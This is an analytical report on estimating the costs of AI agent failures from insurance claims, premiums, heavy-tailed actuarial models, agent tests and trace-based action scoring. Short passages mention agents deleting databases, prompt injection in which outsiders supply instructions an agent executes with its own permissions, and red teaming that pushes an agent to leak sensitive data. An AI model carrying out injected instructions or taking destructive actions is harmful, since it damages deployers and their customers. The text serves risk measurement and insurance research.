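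An agent that deletes a database usually uses a valid login that the deployer gave it. A policy that pays only after unauthorised access to a computer system may therefore not cover the loss, although some cyber policies cover system failures that involve no intruder. Prompt injection is harder to classify, because an outsider supplies the instructions but the agent carries them out with its own permissions. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, treat whether prompt injection counts as unauthorised access as an open question.

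Other losses caused by agents fall under non-cyber policies. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) lists scenarios in which an AI gives a client bad advice, discriminates in lending, or makes trading errors that lower the company's share price. The bad advice would lead to a claim on a professional liability policy, and the trading errors to a claim on a directors' liability policy. Chubb expects many AI incidents to appear as familiar claims like these. Since most of insurers' exposure to agents comes from silent cover, claims handlers often have no reason to ask whether an agent was involved, and the answer may not change what the insurer pays.

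Claims data also miss losses that haven't yet been reported or settled. NetDiligence received 757 ransomware claims for 2020 but only 397 for 2024, and it attributes the apparent fall to late reporting, because other evidence doesn't suggest that ransomware declined. Ransomware victims usually notice the attack at once, but an agent that gives customers wrong information may go unnoticed for months, and a lawsuit over it can take years. Trout and colleagues report that American consumers filed some 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, up 140% from 2024. Studies of closed claims would not yet include most of the eventual costs of those cases.

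Allianz believes that the confirmed losses are "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". That may be true, but Allianz gives no estimate of the hidden losses, and the number of claims would also be low if few losses were hidden. Allianz also sells insurance, so it has an interest in companies taking the risk seriously. Munich Re, whose *Mind the Gap* warns of "silent AI risk" across many kinds of policy, has a similar interest because it sells cover for AI.

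Small losses are more likely than large ones to be missing from claims data. A $10,000 mistake falls below the deductible, so nobody reports it. An insured company that loses $50 million has every reason to look for a policy that might pay, and its lawyers would probably notify several insurers at once. The scarcity of such claims up to mid-2026 is therefore decent evidence that agent failures on that scale were rare among insured firms. It provides almost no evidence about the total of small losses, or about what will happen as companies give agents more authority.

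### Checking the totals

Premiums also provide a rough check on estimates of total losses. Trout and colleagues put global cyber premiums at about $16 billion and total cyber losses "in the tens of trillions" of dollars. Their estimate that insurance covers 1% to 10% of all cyber losses is inconsistent with those figures if all three describe the same year.

Insurers normally pay out less than they collect, because they also have expenses. If they paid less than $16 billion, and that was at least 1% of total losses, then

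total losses < $16 billion / 0.01 = $1.6 trillion.

If insurance covered 10% of losses, the maximum total loss would be $160 billion. Covering even 1% of $10 trillion in losses would require insurers to pay $100 billion, more than six times their premiums. Insurers can lose money in a bad year, but losses on that scale would cause many of them to fail. If the $10 trillion figure is right, insurance covers less than 0.2% of losses and the range of 1% to 10% is wrong.

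The "tens of trillions" may be a forecast or a total over many years, in which case it shouldn't be compared with one year's premiums. It is also implausible as an annual figure, since ten trillion dollars is close to a tenth of the world's annual output. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) extrapolate from cyber claims to an event 100 times larger than the largest of 2020 to 2024. They expect one about every 206 years, each costing $100 billion to $250 billion. Reaching $10 trillion would take 40 to 100 such events in a single year, or the same total in smaller losses that hardly anyone has noticed.

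The check gives only an upper limit. If insurers paid out half their premiums (an assumption for illustration), the same coverage range would imply total losses of $80 billion to $800 billion. That range is still wide because the share of losses that insurance covers is a guess.

A similar calculation for AI would be wrong. Dividing Allianz's $100 million by 10% or 1% gives $1 billion or $10 billion, but the examples behind the $100 million are not agent failures, and the share of cyber losses that insurance covers need not apply to AI. NetDiligence's sample can't be scaled up either. Its average payouts imply a total of about $2.3 billion over five years, or less than $500 million a year, which is a small part of what cyber insurers must have paid worldwide.

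### Inferring losses from prices

An insurer has to set a price before it has many claims, so the price reflects the losses it expects, including kinds that haven't happened yet. In *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021) try to infer these expectations from the price schedules that American insurers file with state regulators. The schedules give premiums for companies of different sizes and for different coverage limits.

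The method infers the loss distribution from filed premiums. The researchers choose a candidate distribution and calculate the average amount the insurer would pay under each limit. They add a fixed percentage for the insurer's other costs, compare the result with the filed premiums, and adjust the distribution until the differences are as small as possible. They repeat this for each insurer and combine the results. The title alludes to the statistician Francis Galton's story about visitors to a fair who guessed the weight of an ox and collectively came very close.

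Premiums for different limits are useful because each increase in the limit adds one layer of possible losses. Suppose an insurer charges the following invented premiums and expects to pay 60% of them out in claims, with at most one claim per customer a year:

| Limit | Premium | Extra premium | Extra expected payments | Average chance of a loss reaching the added layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10,000 | | | |
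| $2 million | $13,000 | $3,000 | $1,800 | 0.18% |
| $5 million | $17,000 | $4,000 | $2,400 | 0.08% |

Raising the limit from $1 million to $2 million adds $1,800 of expected payments for $1 million of extra cover, so the average chance that a loss reaches a given dollar in that layer is 0.18% a year. The next $3 million of cover adds $2,400 of expected payments, so the average chance there is 0.08% a year. A Pareto distribution with a tail index of about 1 fits both numbers, which implies an infinite mean.

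The answer depends heavily on the assumption that insurers expect to pay out 60% of the premium. Insurers have to hold more capital against rare large losses, so they may well expect to pay out a smaller share for the top layer. If that share is 40%, the extra expected payments fall to $1,600 and the average chance to about 0.05%. The fitted tail index is then about 1.5, so the mean is finite. The same premiums can therefore imply an infinite or a finite average loss, depending on an assumption about the insurer's costs that outsiders usually can't check.

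Using many insurers' prices helps if their errors are independent, as the guesses at the fair roughly were. But an insurer that enters a new market may copy a competitor's prices, and copied prices add no information. Larry Ponemon has said that insurers use the institute's survey data to set premiums. To the extent that's true, an analyst who infers losses from premiums may just get the survey's estimates back. Underwriters can also adjust the filed prices for individual customers, so companies don't always pay those prices.

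Still, insurers can judge risk well even with little data. Trout and colleagues give the example of nuclear power, where insurers originally estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years. A later study found this to be of the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period had estimated one per 20,000. The insurers stood to lose money if they were wrong, which is probably a good incentive to estimate carefully. But one success doesn't show that insurers usually estimate the risks of new technologies accurately.

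### What AI premiums, limits and exclusions reveal

The premiums for most existing policies contain little information about agents because insurers didn't consider agents when setting them. Trout and colleagues quote a remark that portfolio managers don't know how exposed they are to AI "because they're not asking those questions". They also found that nearly half of the underwriters in a Lloyd's survey considered their customers' management of AI risk adequate, while only one in five businesses in another survey reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the underwriters may be right, but their confidence doesn't seem to come from data.

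Policies written specifically for AI are more promising. Leung and colleagues found 14 such products and policy extensions in public materials. Munich Re has covered model drift, the gradual decline in a model's accuracy as conditions change, since 2018. In 2025, Armilla launched a product backed by Lloyd's that emphasizes AI errors such as invented facts. Insurers may have started with accuracy because they can test it before selling a policy and agree in advance on the result that triggers a payment. A product therefore shows that an insurer can measure a type of failure, not necessarily that this type costs the least.

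Leung and colleagues also warn that they coded what insurers advertise rather than what the contracts promise. Their count of covered risks is an upper bound, because a contract's detailed wording might still exclude a claim.

A premium for an AI policy would put a ceiling on what the insurer expects to pay. Suppose a deployer pays $30,000 a year for a $1 million limit (again invented). An insurer that wants to make money must expect to pay less than $30,000, so it must think the chance of a loss that uses up the whole limit is below 3% a year. The ceiling is lower once one takes out the other parts of the price:

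| Part of the premium | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected claims | $12,000 |
| Broker's commission, staff and claims handling | $9,000 |
| Return on the capital held against bad years | $5,000 |
| Extra margin because the insurer has little data | $4,000 |

With $12,000 for claims, the chance of a full-limit loss is at most 1.2%. An outsider sees only the $30,000 premium and could overestimate the expected claims by a factor of 2.5. The error also varies between deployers. The hypothetical deployers A and B had the same expected loss of $80,000 but paid premiums of about $113,000 and $256,000. Assuming that 60% of each premium covers claims would give an expected loss of $68,000 for A and $154,000 for B.

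Premiums can also be too low, because new insurers sometimes undercharge to win customers and established ones do so when competition is strong. Cyber premiums rose abruptly in 2020 and 2021 after a surge in ransomware. Trout and colleagues argue that lax standards in the preceding soft market, when insurers competed hard on price, made such swings worse. When a premium doubles, the insurer may expect twice the losses, or it may be correcting a price that was half what it should have been.

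The limit shows how much the insurer is willing to lose on one customer. With a $1 million limit, a $1 million failure and a $20 million failure cost the insurer the same, so the premium doesn't reflect how far losses could exceed $1 million. Trout and colleagues think cover in the billions for a single large company is achievable by 2030, but only if insurers build shared data and standards first. Low limits until then could reflect either a heavy tail or ordinary caution about a new product. An insurer that doesn't know whether the tail index is 1 or 2 would sensibly keep its limits low whichever is true.

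Exclusions are even harder to interpret. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has an endorsement that removes cover for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence" from general liability policies, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed its own exclusion. Some exclusions apply to failures at the model provider, because one such failure could affect many customers at once. An exclusion is evidence that agents cause large losses only if the insurer adopted it because it expects such losses. The insurer may instead be unable to estimate the losses, or may not want to cover a risk it never charged for.

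If an insurer offered otherwise identical policies with and without the AI exclusion, the difference in premiums would be much better evidence, because it would be the closest thing to a market price for the risk. What customers say they would pay is a poor substitute, because it reflects how worried they are rather than what failures cost. In an insurance industry survey that Trout and colleagues cite, more than two-thirds of business leaders were willing to pay at least 10% more for cover against generative AI risks.

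Exclusions will also affect claims studies over the next few years. A deployer whose policy clearly excludes AI has little reason to report an agent's mistake to its insurer, and if it does, the insurer may close the file without payment. An insurer that adds an exclusion in 2027 could therefore report fewer AI losses in 2028 even if its customers' agents fail twice as often.

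## Actuarial models fitted to cyber loss records

Actuaries seldom have a complete record of losses, so they fit probability distributions to the known losses and use those distributions to estimate the rest, including losses larger than any so far. Researchers have done this with cyber incidents since at least 2010. The method could work for agent failures too, but the cyber studies disagree so much that some imply a finite average loss and others an infinite one.

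### Building the model

The standard model describes the number of losses and their size separately, then combines them by simulation. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) sets out the same components to estimate what heavy users of AI subscriptions cost the seller.

The simplest model of the number of losses in a year is the Poisson distribution:

P(N = n) = e^(−λ) λⁿ / n!

Here λ is the average number of losses per year. The formula assumes that losses occur independently at a constant rate, which makes the variance of the count equal to its mean. Real counts usually vary more, because some companies are more careless than others and some years are worse. The negative binomial distribution allows for this with an extra parameter r, which raises the variance to λ + λ²/r.

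If a company averages two losses a year (an invented figure), the Poisson model gives it a 13.5% chance of a year without losses and a 1.7% chance of six or more. A negative binomial model with the same average and r = 1 gives chances of 33% and 8.8%. Gomes considers the Poisson model rarely defensible for subscription data, where many users do nothing in a given month and others are active in bursts.

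Actuaries often model the size of ordinary losses with the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. If the median is M and the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ, the mean is M × e^(σ²/2). The mean is 1.6 times the median when σ = 1 and about 29 times the median when σ = 2.6.

Large losses usually get their own formula, the generalised Pareto distribution. For a loss X above a threshold u, it gives the chance that the excess over u is more than y:

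P(X − u > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β stretches the distribution, and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. The tail index a is 1/ξ, so the mean is infinite if ξ is 1 or more. When β = ξu, the formula reduces to the ordinary Pareto distribution. The main justification for the formula is a theorem from extreme value theory, which shows that if the distribution of excesses settles into a fixed shape as the threshold rises, it must be this one. Some researchers, including Dacorogna and colleagues, call ξ itself the tail index, so in their papers a higher index means a heavier tail.

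A computer then simulates 100,000 years. For each year it draws the number of losses, randomly classes each loss as ordinary or large, draws its size and adds up the total. It draws a large loss from a Pareto distribution by generating a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculating u × (1 − U)^(−1/a). The analyst then sorts the annual totals and reads off the mean, the percentiles and the expected shortfall.

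In an invented example, a company's ordinary losses average $25,000, and one loss in ten exceeds $100,000. These large losses follow a Pareto distribution with shape parameter a, so their 99.9th percentile is $100,000 × 1,000^(1/a).

| Tail index | Mean large loss | 99.9th percentile of large losses | Mean annual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $300,000 | $10 million | $105,000 |
| 1.1 | $1.1 million | About $53 million | $265,000 |

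The annual mean is two and a half times as high in the bottom row, although nine losses in ten are the same. The company would have about two large losses in ten years, far too few to tell the rows apart. Simulation can't help, because it only works out the consequences of the tail index the analyst chose. If that index is 1 or less, the simulated mean keeps rising as the analyst simulates more years.

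### Estimating the tail index

An analyst first has to choose the threshold. If it is too low, ordinary losses distort the estimate of the tail, and if it is too high, hardly any losses remain. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* gives a rough rule of keeping the largest 1% to 5% of the sample, so an analyst with a database of 1,000 losses would keep 10 to 50.

The most common way to estimate the index from those losses is the Hill estimator:

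a = k / [ln(X₁/u) + ln(X₂/u) + … + ln(X_k/u)]

The Hill estimator of the tail index divides the number of losses above a threshold by the sum of the natural logarithms of each loss's ratio to the threshold. For five invented losses above a $100,000 threshold ($120,000, $150,000, $200,000, $400,000 and $2 million), the logarithms add up to 5.66, so the estimate is 5/5.66 = 0.88, which implies an infinite mean. Without the $2 million loss, the estimate is 4/2.67 = 1.5, which implies a mean of $300,000 for losses above the threshold.

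Analysts repeat the calculation for many thresholds and look for a range in which the estimate barely changes. For the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, Canada, the estimate levels off at about 0.85 near the top 5% of the data. For some datasets, it never levels off. Analysts also commonly plot the average excess over the threshold against the threshold, which should give a straight line if the generalised Pareto distribution fits. This check fails when the mean is infinite, which is the case analysts most need to detect.

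The standard error of the Hill estimate is approximately a/√k. With 30 large losses and an estimate of 1.3, the 95% interval is

1.3 ± 1.96 × 1.3/√30 = 1.3 ± 0.47,

or about 0.8 to 1.8. With a threshold of $100,000, an index of 1.8 gives a mean of $225,000 and a 99.9th percentile of $4.6 million. An index of 0.8 gives an infinite mean and a 99.9th percentile of more than $560 million. The data therefore cannot show that the mean is finite.

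If the estimated tail index stayed at 1.3, it would take about 73 large losses to exclude an index of 1. If those were the top 5% of a database, the database would have to contain nearly 1,500 losses. With an estimate of 1.1, it would take about 465 large losses and a database of over 9,000. These numbers are optimistic because the formula assumes that the losses are independent and that the tail follows a power law.

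### Correcting for deductibles and limits

An analyst who knows the policy terms can correct insurance records for both the deductible and the limit. Let d be the deductible, M the deductible plus the limit, f(x) the probability density of a loss of size x, and S(x) the chance that a loss exceeds x. Each claim then contributes one of two terms to the likelihood:

loss between d and M: f(x) / S(d)

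loss that reached M: S(M) / S(d)

Dividing by S(d) accounts for the insurer seeing only losses above the deductible. For a loss that used up the whole limit, the analyst knows only that it was at least M, so the formula uses the probability of a loss of at least M. The best-fitting model maximizes the product of all the terms. Gomes describes the same treatment for users who reach their usage cap.

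For a Pareto tail that starts at or below the deductible, the estimate is the number of claims that stayed below M, divided by the sum of ln(x/d) over all claims, with M in place of x for claims that reached M. If the five losses above come from policies with a $100,000 deductible and a $900,000 limit, the insurer records the $2 million loss as $1 million.

| Treatment of the largest loss | Estimated tail index |
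|---|---|
| True size known | 0.88 |
| "At least $1 million" | 0.80 |
| Exactly $1 million | 1.01 |
| Left out | 1.50 |

Treating the recorded $1 million as the true loss, or leaving the claim out, makes the tail look lighter than it is. The correction comes closest to the estimate with full information, but five losses are too few to estimate the tail index reliably.

The number of losses needs a similar correction. If an insurer receives ten claims a year above a $50,000 deductible, and the fitted model puts 20% of losses above $50,000, its customers had about 50 losses that year. The estimate of the other 40 depends entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution below $50,000, where the insurer has no data. The method also can't count covered losses that nobody reported.

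### Breaches measured in records

Many studies measure the size of a breach by the number of records lost, because companies disclose that number much more often than the cost. Maillart and Sornette's *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010) found a tail index of about 0.7 for the number of personal identities lost per event, which means that a breach ten times as large is only about a fifth as likely.

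*The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2016) fitted a Pareto distribution with an upper limit to breaches from 2000 to 2015. The distribution's index fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, which means the tail was getting heavier. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found a similar fall for breaches caused by hacking, from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015.

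By contrast, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) found in *Hype and Heavy Tails* that neither the size nor the frequency of breaches had changed over time, as CISA reports. They studied 2,253 American breaches from a public list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer organisation, and fitted a lognormal distribution to the sizes and a negative binomial distribution to the daily counts. A heavy-tailed distribution produces a few enormous breaches in some years and none in others, which can look like a trend.

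These results may be compatible. Edwards and colleagues looked at breaches of all sizes and causes, including lost laptops and misdirected mail, while the 2019 study found a strong trend only among the largest events. The choice between a lognormal and a Pareto distribution also matters less than it seems, because a lognormal tail and a Pareto tail with an upper limit fitted the largest hacks in the 2019 study equally well.

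### From records to dollars

An infinite mean for records does not imply an infinite mean for dollars, because cost rises more slowly than the number of records. If cost is proportional to records^b, then

tail index of cost = tail index of records / b.

If the number of records lost has a tail index of 0.7 and cost rises with records raised to the power 0.76, as Jacobs found in Ponemon's data, then dollar losses have an index of 0.92 and their mean is still infinite. With an exponent of 0.32, the index is 2.2 and the mean is finite. The scatter of individual breaches around the fitted line makes large losses more common but doesn't change the index, as long as the scatter has a lighter tail.

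The exponent of 0.32 comes from *The True Cost of a Data Breach* (Jorion and Freund, 2023), an article for the professional association ISACA. The article uses data on breaches since 2013 from Advisen, which collects loss data for insurers. Of more than 62,000 breaches with a known number of records, only 1.8% had a recorded cost, which left 1,101 usable cases. A flat $180 per record explained 8% of the variation in cost, and Jacobs's formula explained 13%. A new line fitted to the logarithms of cost and number of records explained 29%. It implies that a breach with ten times as many records costs about twice as much.

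Adding other facts about the company and the breach raised this to 36%. Legal proceedings multiplied the expected cost by about 2.7, and being in the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, multiplied it by about 4.5. When Jorion and Freund fitted separate models to breaches before 2019 and from 2019 onwards, legal proceedings multiplied the cost by about 5 in the earlier period and 2.4 in the later one. They did not test the models on data they had held back, so some of these effects may not apply to new breaches.

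Using regression models to fill in missing breach costs, as has been proposed, is risky for estimating the tail of the loss distribution. A regression predicts a typical cost for each breach and leaves out the scatter around it, which accounts for most of the variation. If an analyst fills in 98% of a database this way, the result will contain too few extreme losses. Cost data are also more complete for older breaches, so the breaches with known costs may not resemble those without.

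*IRIS 2020*, a study by the security data firm Cyentia, gives probabilities instead of a single predicted cost. A breach of 1,000 records has a 6% chance of costing more than $10 million, and a breach of 100 million records has a better than 50% chance. The larger breach involves 100,000 times as many records but is only about eight times as likely to exceed $10 million.

### Losses measured in dollars

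Romanosky (2016), one of the best-known studies of dollar losses, used about 12,000 incidents from Advisen. According to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), the typical breach cost about $200,000, and most incidents cost less than 0.4% of the company's annual revenue. CISA compares the 921 incidents whose cost is known with Cyentia's later selection from the Advisen database and with cyber losses that Biener and colleagues (2015) took from SAS OpRisk, a database of companies' operational losses.

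| Sample | Losses | Mean | Median | Mean / median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanosky, Advisen 2005–2015 | 921 | $7.8 million | $250,000 | 31 |
| Cyentia, Advisen 2009–2019 | 1,900 | $19.1 million | $196,000 | 97 |
| Biener and colleagues, SAS OpRisk | 994 | $40.5 million | $1.87 million | 22 |

Between the two Advisen samples, the mean more than doubled while the median fell. Just over 40 extra losses of $500 million each, out of 1,900, would raise the mean this much even if nothing had changed for most companies. Advisen takes its costs from published estimates, court records and freedom of information requests, so it presumably misses many small losses that never became public. The SAS sample must contain even fewer small losses, because half of its losses exceed $1.87 million.

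Small samples are even more sensitive to a single large loss. CISA describes 38 incidents at American government bodies with a mean cost of $3.3 million. Removing the costliest incident lowers the mean to $1.1 million.

*What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) fits a generalised Pareto distribution to dollar losses above a threshold, using an operational loss database. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* cites a tail index of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, based partly on that paper. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) combines the same approach with a regression that lets the distribution vary by type of event, and tests whether the usual ways of classifying cyber events improve loss forecasts.

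Cyentia's *IRIS 2025* (2025) reports that what it calls a "tail loss" has grown fivefold, to $32 million, and that costs have grown eightfold as a share of revenue. The median loss for professional services firms is 25 times what it was 15 years ago, while losses among retailers have fallen sharply. These figures also come largely from Advisen's database, now owned by Zywave, so they don't independently confirm the earlier studies. If the growth is real, a model fitted to 15 years of losses will underestimate current ones unless the analyst adjusts for it. But if expensive incidents are just more likely to be recorded now, that adjustment will make the estimates too high.

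### Why studies disagree about the mean

Competent analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same losses. Romanosky's figures, for example, fit a lognormal distribution well. Their median is $250,000 and their mean is $7.84 million, which gives a σ of about 2.6. At that σ, a sample of 921 should contain about one loss above $750 million, and the largest loss in the sample was $750 million.

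A lognormal distribution always has a finite mean, but the Hill estimator can suggest otherwise. Applied to a very large sample from this distribution, it would give:

| Losses used | Hill estimate | Apparent mean |
|---|---|---|
| Largest 5% | 0.91 | Infinite |
| Largest 1% | 1.12 | Finite |
| Largest 0.1% | 1.38 | Finite |

An analyst who followed the usual rule of keeping the top 5% of losses would conclude that the mean was infinite, when it is $7.84 million. Keeping only the top 1% would give the right answer, but would leave just nine losses from a sample of 921.

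In *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), 5% of losses exceed $10 million, 1.4% exceed $100 million and 0.17% exceed $1 billion. The tail index is 0.55 between the first two thresholds and 0.92 between the last two. A pure Pareto distribution would have the same index throughout, so the tail seems to get lighter as losses grow. If the index rises above 1 beyond $1 billion and stays there, the mean is finite, but very few losses are large enough to check this.

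The mean loss in that study is about 160 times the median. A lognormal distribution with that ratio and 5% of losses above $10 million would put about 0.9% of losses above $100 million and 0.1% above $1 billion. The actual shares are roughly 60% higher, so the lognormal somewhat understates how often the largest losses occur, even if it describes the rest well.

Studies also differ in which companies and events they combine. A mixture of small shops and multinational banks can have a heavier tail than either group alone, because differences in company size add to the spread of losses. The 2022 study mentions regression results in which the mean may be infinite for some types of risk and company but not for others. A single tail index for "cyber losses" may therefore not describe any particular company.

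Similar disagreements arise with banks' operational losses. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* describes a study of these losses in which the indices for eight business lines ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, but only two of them by a statistically significant margin.

Real losses are finite, but according to the paper, a model with an infinite mean can still fit them better. A better fit is a good reason to use the model for percentiles, which are always finite, but a company can't set a budget from an infinite expected loss. Expected shortfall doesn't help, because it is infinite whenever the mean is. An analyst can instead report percentiles together with the mean loss up to a stated ceiling, such as the company's total assets.

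### Pooling losses with infinite means

Insurance normally works because the average of many independent losses is more predictable than one loss. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that sharing Pareto losses with an infinite mean instead increases risk. If several companies share such losses, each company's share is more likely to exceed any given amount above the smallest possible loss than its own loss would have been. Earlier work had shown this only for extremely large amounts.

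A case with two companies shows how this works. Suppose each has one independent loss of at least m, with a tail index of exactly 1. Alone, a company loses more than x with probability m/x. If the two companies split the total equally, the probability for each becomes

m/x + (m²/2x²) × ln(2x/m − 1).

The extra term is positive for every x above m, so sharing raises the chance of paying more than x. With m = $100,000, the chance of paying more than $1 million rises from 10% to 11.5%. In a pool of 100 such companies, the median share is about $640,000, compared with $200,000 for a company on its own.

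When companies pool their losses, each pays only part of its own loss but also part of everyone else's. If losses have an infinite mean, the higher chance of having to help pay for a catastrophe outweighs the smaller share of it. If the mean is finite, this can't happen at every amount, because a company's share of the pooled losses has the same mean as a single loss. For a tail index of 1.5, for example, pooling two losses lowers the chance of paying more than $1 million from 3.2% to 2.7%.

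*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* applies this to the market and shows that companies facing such losses gain nothing by sharing them. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes further extensions, including to losses that don't all have the same distribution.

In practice, policy limits and companies' assets cap losses, which makes the mean finite. If each loss in the pool of 100 is capped at $10 million, the mean is about $560,000, and the chance that a company's share exceeds $1 million falls well below 1%, compared with a 10% chance of losing that much without pooling. Pooling then works roughly as it does for other insurance.

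But a cap removes the problem only if it is low relative to the size of the pool. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the original result still holds over a wide range of amounts if the cap is high enough. The paper's argument implies that in a pool with equal shares, the result holds up to the cap divided by the number of companies. With a $10 million cap and 100 companies, that limit is $100,000, which is the smallest possible loss, so the problem disappears. With a $10 billion cap, the problem persists up to $100 million.

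The theorem is therefore of little concern to an insurer that sells thousands of policies with modest limits. The limits protect the insurer but not society, because losses above them fall on the insured company or, if it runs out of money, on its customers and creditors. Chen and colleagues also prove the theorem for one model of dependent losses, in which a common shock raises all the losses together.

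### What could carry over to agents

The model's structure should work for AI agents with few changes. Analysts could still separate frequency from severity, correct insurance claims for deductibles and limits, and test how much the results depend on the threshold. For the number of losses, a negative binomial distribution is probably a better starting point than a Poisson, because an agent that misunderstands an instruction may repeat the same mistake many times before anyone notices.

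Frequencies from cyber studies would be misleading as estimates of how often agents fail. Cyentia estimated in 2020 that one in four of the thousand largest American companies would have at least one loss event in a year, compared with fewer than 2% of small and medium-sized ones. In a Poisson model, a one-in-four chance corresponds to about 0.29 events per company a year. These rates largely reflect crime, but a company that doubles its agent's workload could double its losses from the agent's own errors even if cyber crime stayed the same.

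The fitted tail indices shouldn't carry over either. CISA concludes that cyber losses and other operational losses come from different processes and need separate models, and agent errors may well need a third. The closest cyber losses are probably those without an attacker. CISA reproduces the following costs for smaller firms from NetDiligence's 2019 claims study:

| Cause | Claims | Median | Mean | Largest |
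|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff mistake | 120 | $25,000 | $78,000 | $2.5 million |
| Programming error | 24 | $63,000 | $305,000 | $3.6 million |
| System glitch | 10 | $79,000 | $1.9 million | $17.5 million |
| Hacker | 285 | $74,000 | $337,000 | $7.4 million |

The medians for programming errors and system glitches are close to the median for hackers, so accidents can cost about as much as attacks. One of the ten glitch claims accounts for over 90% of the glitch total, so the mean is not very informative and a tail fitted to these claims would mostly reflect that one.

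The number of records is also a poor measure of size for most agent failures. A better measure is the amount a payment agent can send or the systems a coding agent can change. Agent losses may be easier to analyze than cyber losses, because traces could show which action caused a loss and how much money or data it affected. Gomes points out that the cost of using an AI model, unlike a medical claim, similarly breaks down into components the seller can observe, such as the text the model processes and the tools it calls.

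A deployer can also cap some losses. If an agent can send at most $50,000 a day and staff check its payments every evening, the direct loss from misdirected payments can't exceed $50,000 before someone has a chance to notice, whatever tail index the cyber studies suggest. The cap doesn't limit losses from lawsuits by customers the agent has harmed, so the deployer would still have to estimate the tail of its third-party losses.

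## Agent tests and activity logs as a source of failure rates

An agent's deployer can directly investigate how often the agent will fail, which cyber loss records can't show. The deployer can run the agent on thousands of test tasks and count the failures, or check the logs of tasks the agent has already done. Either method can produce a failure rate within weeks, but neither helps much in estimating what a failure costs.

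### Why insurers want test results

Insurers have few claims that involve agents, and those claims become outdated quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, if a liability claim takes two years to settle, the agent that caused it could handle tasks only about 1/64 as long as current agents can. Newer agents may make fewer mistakes on the same work, but deployers also give them longer and riskier jobs, so an old claim could overstate or understate the current risk.

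Tests can also separate careful deployers from careless ones. Two companies that use the same model may have very different failure rates because they give it different tools, instructions and safeguards. If an insurer charges both an industry-average premium, the careful company pays for the other's failures and may decide not to buy insurance.

Trout's employer sells AI insurance, so it benefits if the market accepts test results in place of a long claims history. The argument is still sound, because established insurers don't have a long history of agent claims either.

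### A premium based on tests

Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula, which they describe as schematic:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × correlation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three factors give the expected loss, using probability in place of frequency. The system factor adjusts for the agent's design and safeguards, the sector factor adjusts for its industry, and the loading covers losses that could hit many customers at once.

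The hypothetical deployer A, with 200,000 tasks a year and one failure per 50,000, has an expected loss of $80,000. With invented factors of 0.9 for a well-protected system, 1.3 for a risky sector and 1.1 for correlation, and a 10% profit margin, its premium would be

$80,000 × 0.9 × 1.3 × 1.1 / (1 − 0.1) = $114,400.

In ordinary tests, testers estimate the probability of failure by giving the agent realistic tasks and counting how often it fails. Adversarial tests, or red teaming, help estimate severity, because the testers try to make the agent do as much damage as possible, for example by leaking the most sensitive data it can reach. To put a dollar value on that damage, the insurer would use incident records and the cost of similar failures that didn't involve AI.

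An adversarial test might show that an attack works in 5 of 50 attempts, but the number of successful attacks in a year also depends on how often people try it, which no test of the agent can measure.

Red teaming gives a lower bound on the worst case, though Trout and colleagues write that it bounds the upper end of severity. If testers get an agent to leak 10,000 records, the worst case is at least that bad, and real attackers may have more time and better methods. A cap on the agent's access or spending gives a more reliable upper bound.

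Errors in the factors multiply, as they do in survey estimates of lost customers. The insurer could also count safeguards twice, once in the failure rate measured in tests and again in the system factor. The formula starts from the average loss, so deployer B, which has a one-in-fifty chance of losing $4 million, gets the same premium as A unless the insurer adjusts another factor.

### Scoring each action

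Xu and colleagues would price each task separately, using its trace. A program sorts every tool call into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting. It then scores the action on five dimensions: how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent is, when the action comes in the task, and how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss. The scores combine as

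action score = irreversibility × (weighted sum of the other four).

| Action | Irreversibility |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching | 0 |
| Writing to a file with version control | 0.10 |
| Deleting something that staff can restore | 0.70 |
| Sending an email | 0.80 |
| Completing a financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Deleting permanently | 1.00 |

Irreversibility multiplies everything else in the score, so an action that only reads data scores zero no matter how much data is involved. It is also by far the most useful of the five dimensions in the simulation. Removing it lowers the rank correlation between the estimated and true failure probabilities from 0.948 to 0.751, while removing any other dimension changes the correlation by less than 0.01.

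The score for the whole trace, R, is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average for the worst fifth of the actions. One dangerous action therefore can't disappear among many harmless ones. By default, the probability of a claim is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6R)),

though an insurer would have to refit the 3 and the 6 for each kind of work. The expected claim is p times the expected payment after the deductible and limit, with reductions for the share the customer bears and for doubt about whether the agent caused the loss.

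In the paper's worked example, an agent fixes code that reads dates and then runs a migration (a bulk change) on a live database. Eight of its ten actions are reads or checks and score zero. Editing the code scores 0.081 and the migration scores 0.621. This gives an R of 0.290 and a 22% chance of a claim. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

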